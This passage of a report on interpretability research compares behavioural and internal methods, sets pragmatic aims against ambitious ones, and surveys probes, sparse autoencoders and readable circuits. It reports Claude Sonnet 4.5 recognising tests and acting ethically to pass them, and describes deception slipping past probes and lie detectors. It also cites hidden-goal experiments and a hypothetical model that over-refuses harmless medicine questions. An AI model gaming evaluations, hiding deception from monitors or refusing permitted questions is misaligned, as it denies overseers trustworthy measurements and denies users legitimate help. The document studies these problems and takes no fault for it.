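Friedman and Duede would start by studying behaviour. They borrow two examples from Krakauer and other neuroscientists. Someone who had only an ostrich feather to study would be unlikely to discover flight. Certain fish find objects in the dark with weak electric fields, and adjust these fields to avoid jamming each other. Researchers had studied this response with signals that covered the whole fish. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that such broad signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produces narrow ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise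 have missed.

Friedman and Duede treat conversation as a language model's natural environment. They suggest varying the model's training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. This could distinguish between explanations that a probe can't tell apart. For example, a model might believe a statement or only accept it for some purpose, as a lawyer may treat a client as innocent in court without believing it. To find out which, researchers would change what is at stake and check whether the model still relies on the statement.

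Friedman and Duede don't want to abandon work on internals. In the fish example, the researchers used behaviour to decide where to look inside. Their advice is sensible for interpretability, which often studies a model on a handful of artificial prompts. As Friedman and Duede acknowledge, the advice is harder to follow when a model behaves differently because it has detected a test.

These levels are mostly useful for answering different questions. Suppose a model keeps refusing harmless questions about medicines. Behavioural tests could show which wordings cause the refusals, and researchers could use a direction to make the refusals less frequent. An attribution graph might reveal which features caused one particular refusal, and the training history might show which examples taught the model to refuse. A general law of learning would probably not help with this problem, though it might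 be the only one of these that could predict how a model ten times larger would perform. A complete understanding, as this report defines it, would require most of these levels.

### What partial understanding has been good for

Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote in May 2025 that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent". The clearest counterexample came later that year, when Anthropic was testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

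Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in a model's activations for awareness of being tested and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%, so the company learned something that its behavioural tests had missed. That figure may be too low, because the method only partly removed the awareness. It may also be too high, because steering can disturb a model in other ways, which Google DeepMind calls a central difficulty. Steering the model equally hard in random directions would be a useful check.

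This success doesn't vindicate the study of components, and Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly count it in favour of their own approach. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, much as in representation engineering, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them. The researchers also had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

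Sparse autoencoders have been more useful when researchers didn't know what to look for. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to find it. This is a good test because there is a right answer. Google DeepMind lists extracting a hidden goal among the things autoencoders have helped with, along with discovering that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing.

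Autoencoder features have done worse on tasks with a clear target. The team at Google DeepMind found that classifiers built from them mostly coped no better with unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, though it had expected them to. Results on removing knowledge from models were similarly poor. The team concluded that someone who already knows what they want to study should build a set of examples of it. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

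Interpretability has also helped people build better models. Chris Potts's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives several examples. In 2013 two researchers used a new method for looking inside image networks to find one that set a record. The discovery of induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence, later led to improvements in a rival to the transformer. Potts says he could make a very long list. Yet the blog companion to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) says most work in the field hasn't led to practical improvements. Both could be right, since a small share of the papers in a large field can still add up to many useful results.

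### Pragmatic and ambitious aims

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. It would now work on specific problems that matter for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The researchers would choose a task with a measurable result, such as stopping a model from behaving differently in tests, and try the simplest method first. They would still explore out of curiosity, but aim to start looking for a task that could confirm their findings after about two weeks.

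The Google DeepMind team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and named several obstacles. Features seem to overlap across layers as well as within them, and replacement models still have errors that show no sign of going away. Models now work through long chains of steps and use tools, so a single answer may depend on many passes through the network. When a researcher removes one part of a model, other parts compensate, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Hendrycks and Hiscott expected much the same problems, but the team drew a milder conclusion. It couldn't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would succeed with more time, and regarded it as one bet among several.

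Nanda explained the change in a December 2025 talk. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the test of Sonnet 4.5 as an example of a simple method doing better than complex ones. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a long-standing sceptic thanked him for saying so publicly and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

Another commenter thought that planning for a payoff within ten years would steer people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. A third replied that most progress comes from small improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* also objects to judging work by a chosen measure. The team had itself warned about this, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". Such a detector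 could get a perfect score and still miss any model that deceives more carefully.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* is the fullest defence of the original aim. Its author, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but speaks only for themselves, compares behavioural tests to adding print statements to a faulty program. Each test supplies a little information, and a programmer can remain confused for a long time. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state, often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. The author also worries that fixes nobody understands may stop working in a future model without warning. Someone who knows why a fix works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail.

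The author argues that researchers can measure progress in ambitious work. They can check whether descriptions of neurons are good enough to replace the neurons, and whether a circuit still works when they remove the rest of the network. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use easier ones for now.

The circuits researchers use to explain models' behaviour have become much simpler. In 2022 researchers explained how a small model picks the right name in sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Their circuit left out the MLP layers but still had more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total. OpenAI has since trained models in which most of the weights are zero, and can explain behaviours of similar complexity in them with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A person can often understand one of these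 circuits fully in a day. But these are new models that OpenAI trained to be readable, and randomly chosen parts of them are much harder to interpret than the published circuits. The author hopes the approach could lead to a readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, which would then help researchers make a readable GPT-2.

One reader of the post thought full understanding was unattainable even if a person had to answer only one question at a time and had unlimited time. To be certain of an answer, the person would have to account for the whole model to show that nothing elsewhere in it invalidates the answer. Like Park's objection, this is a stronger argument against guaranteed answers than against well-supported ones, though the reader doubted that settling for a well-supported answer should be called "ambitious".

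Another reader defended the ambitious aim by arguing that simple methods may stop working as people rely on them. If developers train a model until a probe no longer detects deception, the model may learn to deceive in ways the probe can't detect. People who understood the mechanism might be able to correct the cause of the deception, and the deception might be harder to hide. Nobody has yet shown this in a large model, and the post's author accepts that full understanding "might not even be possible".
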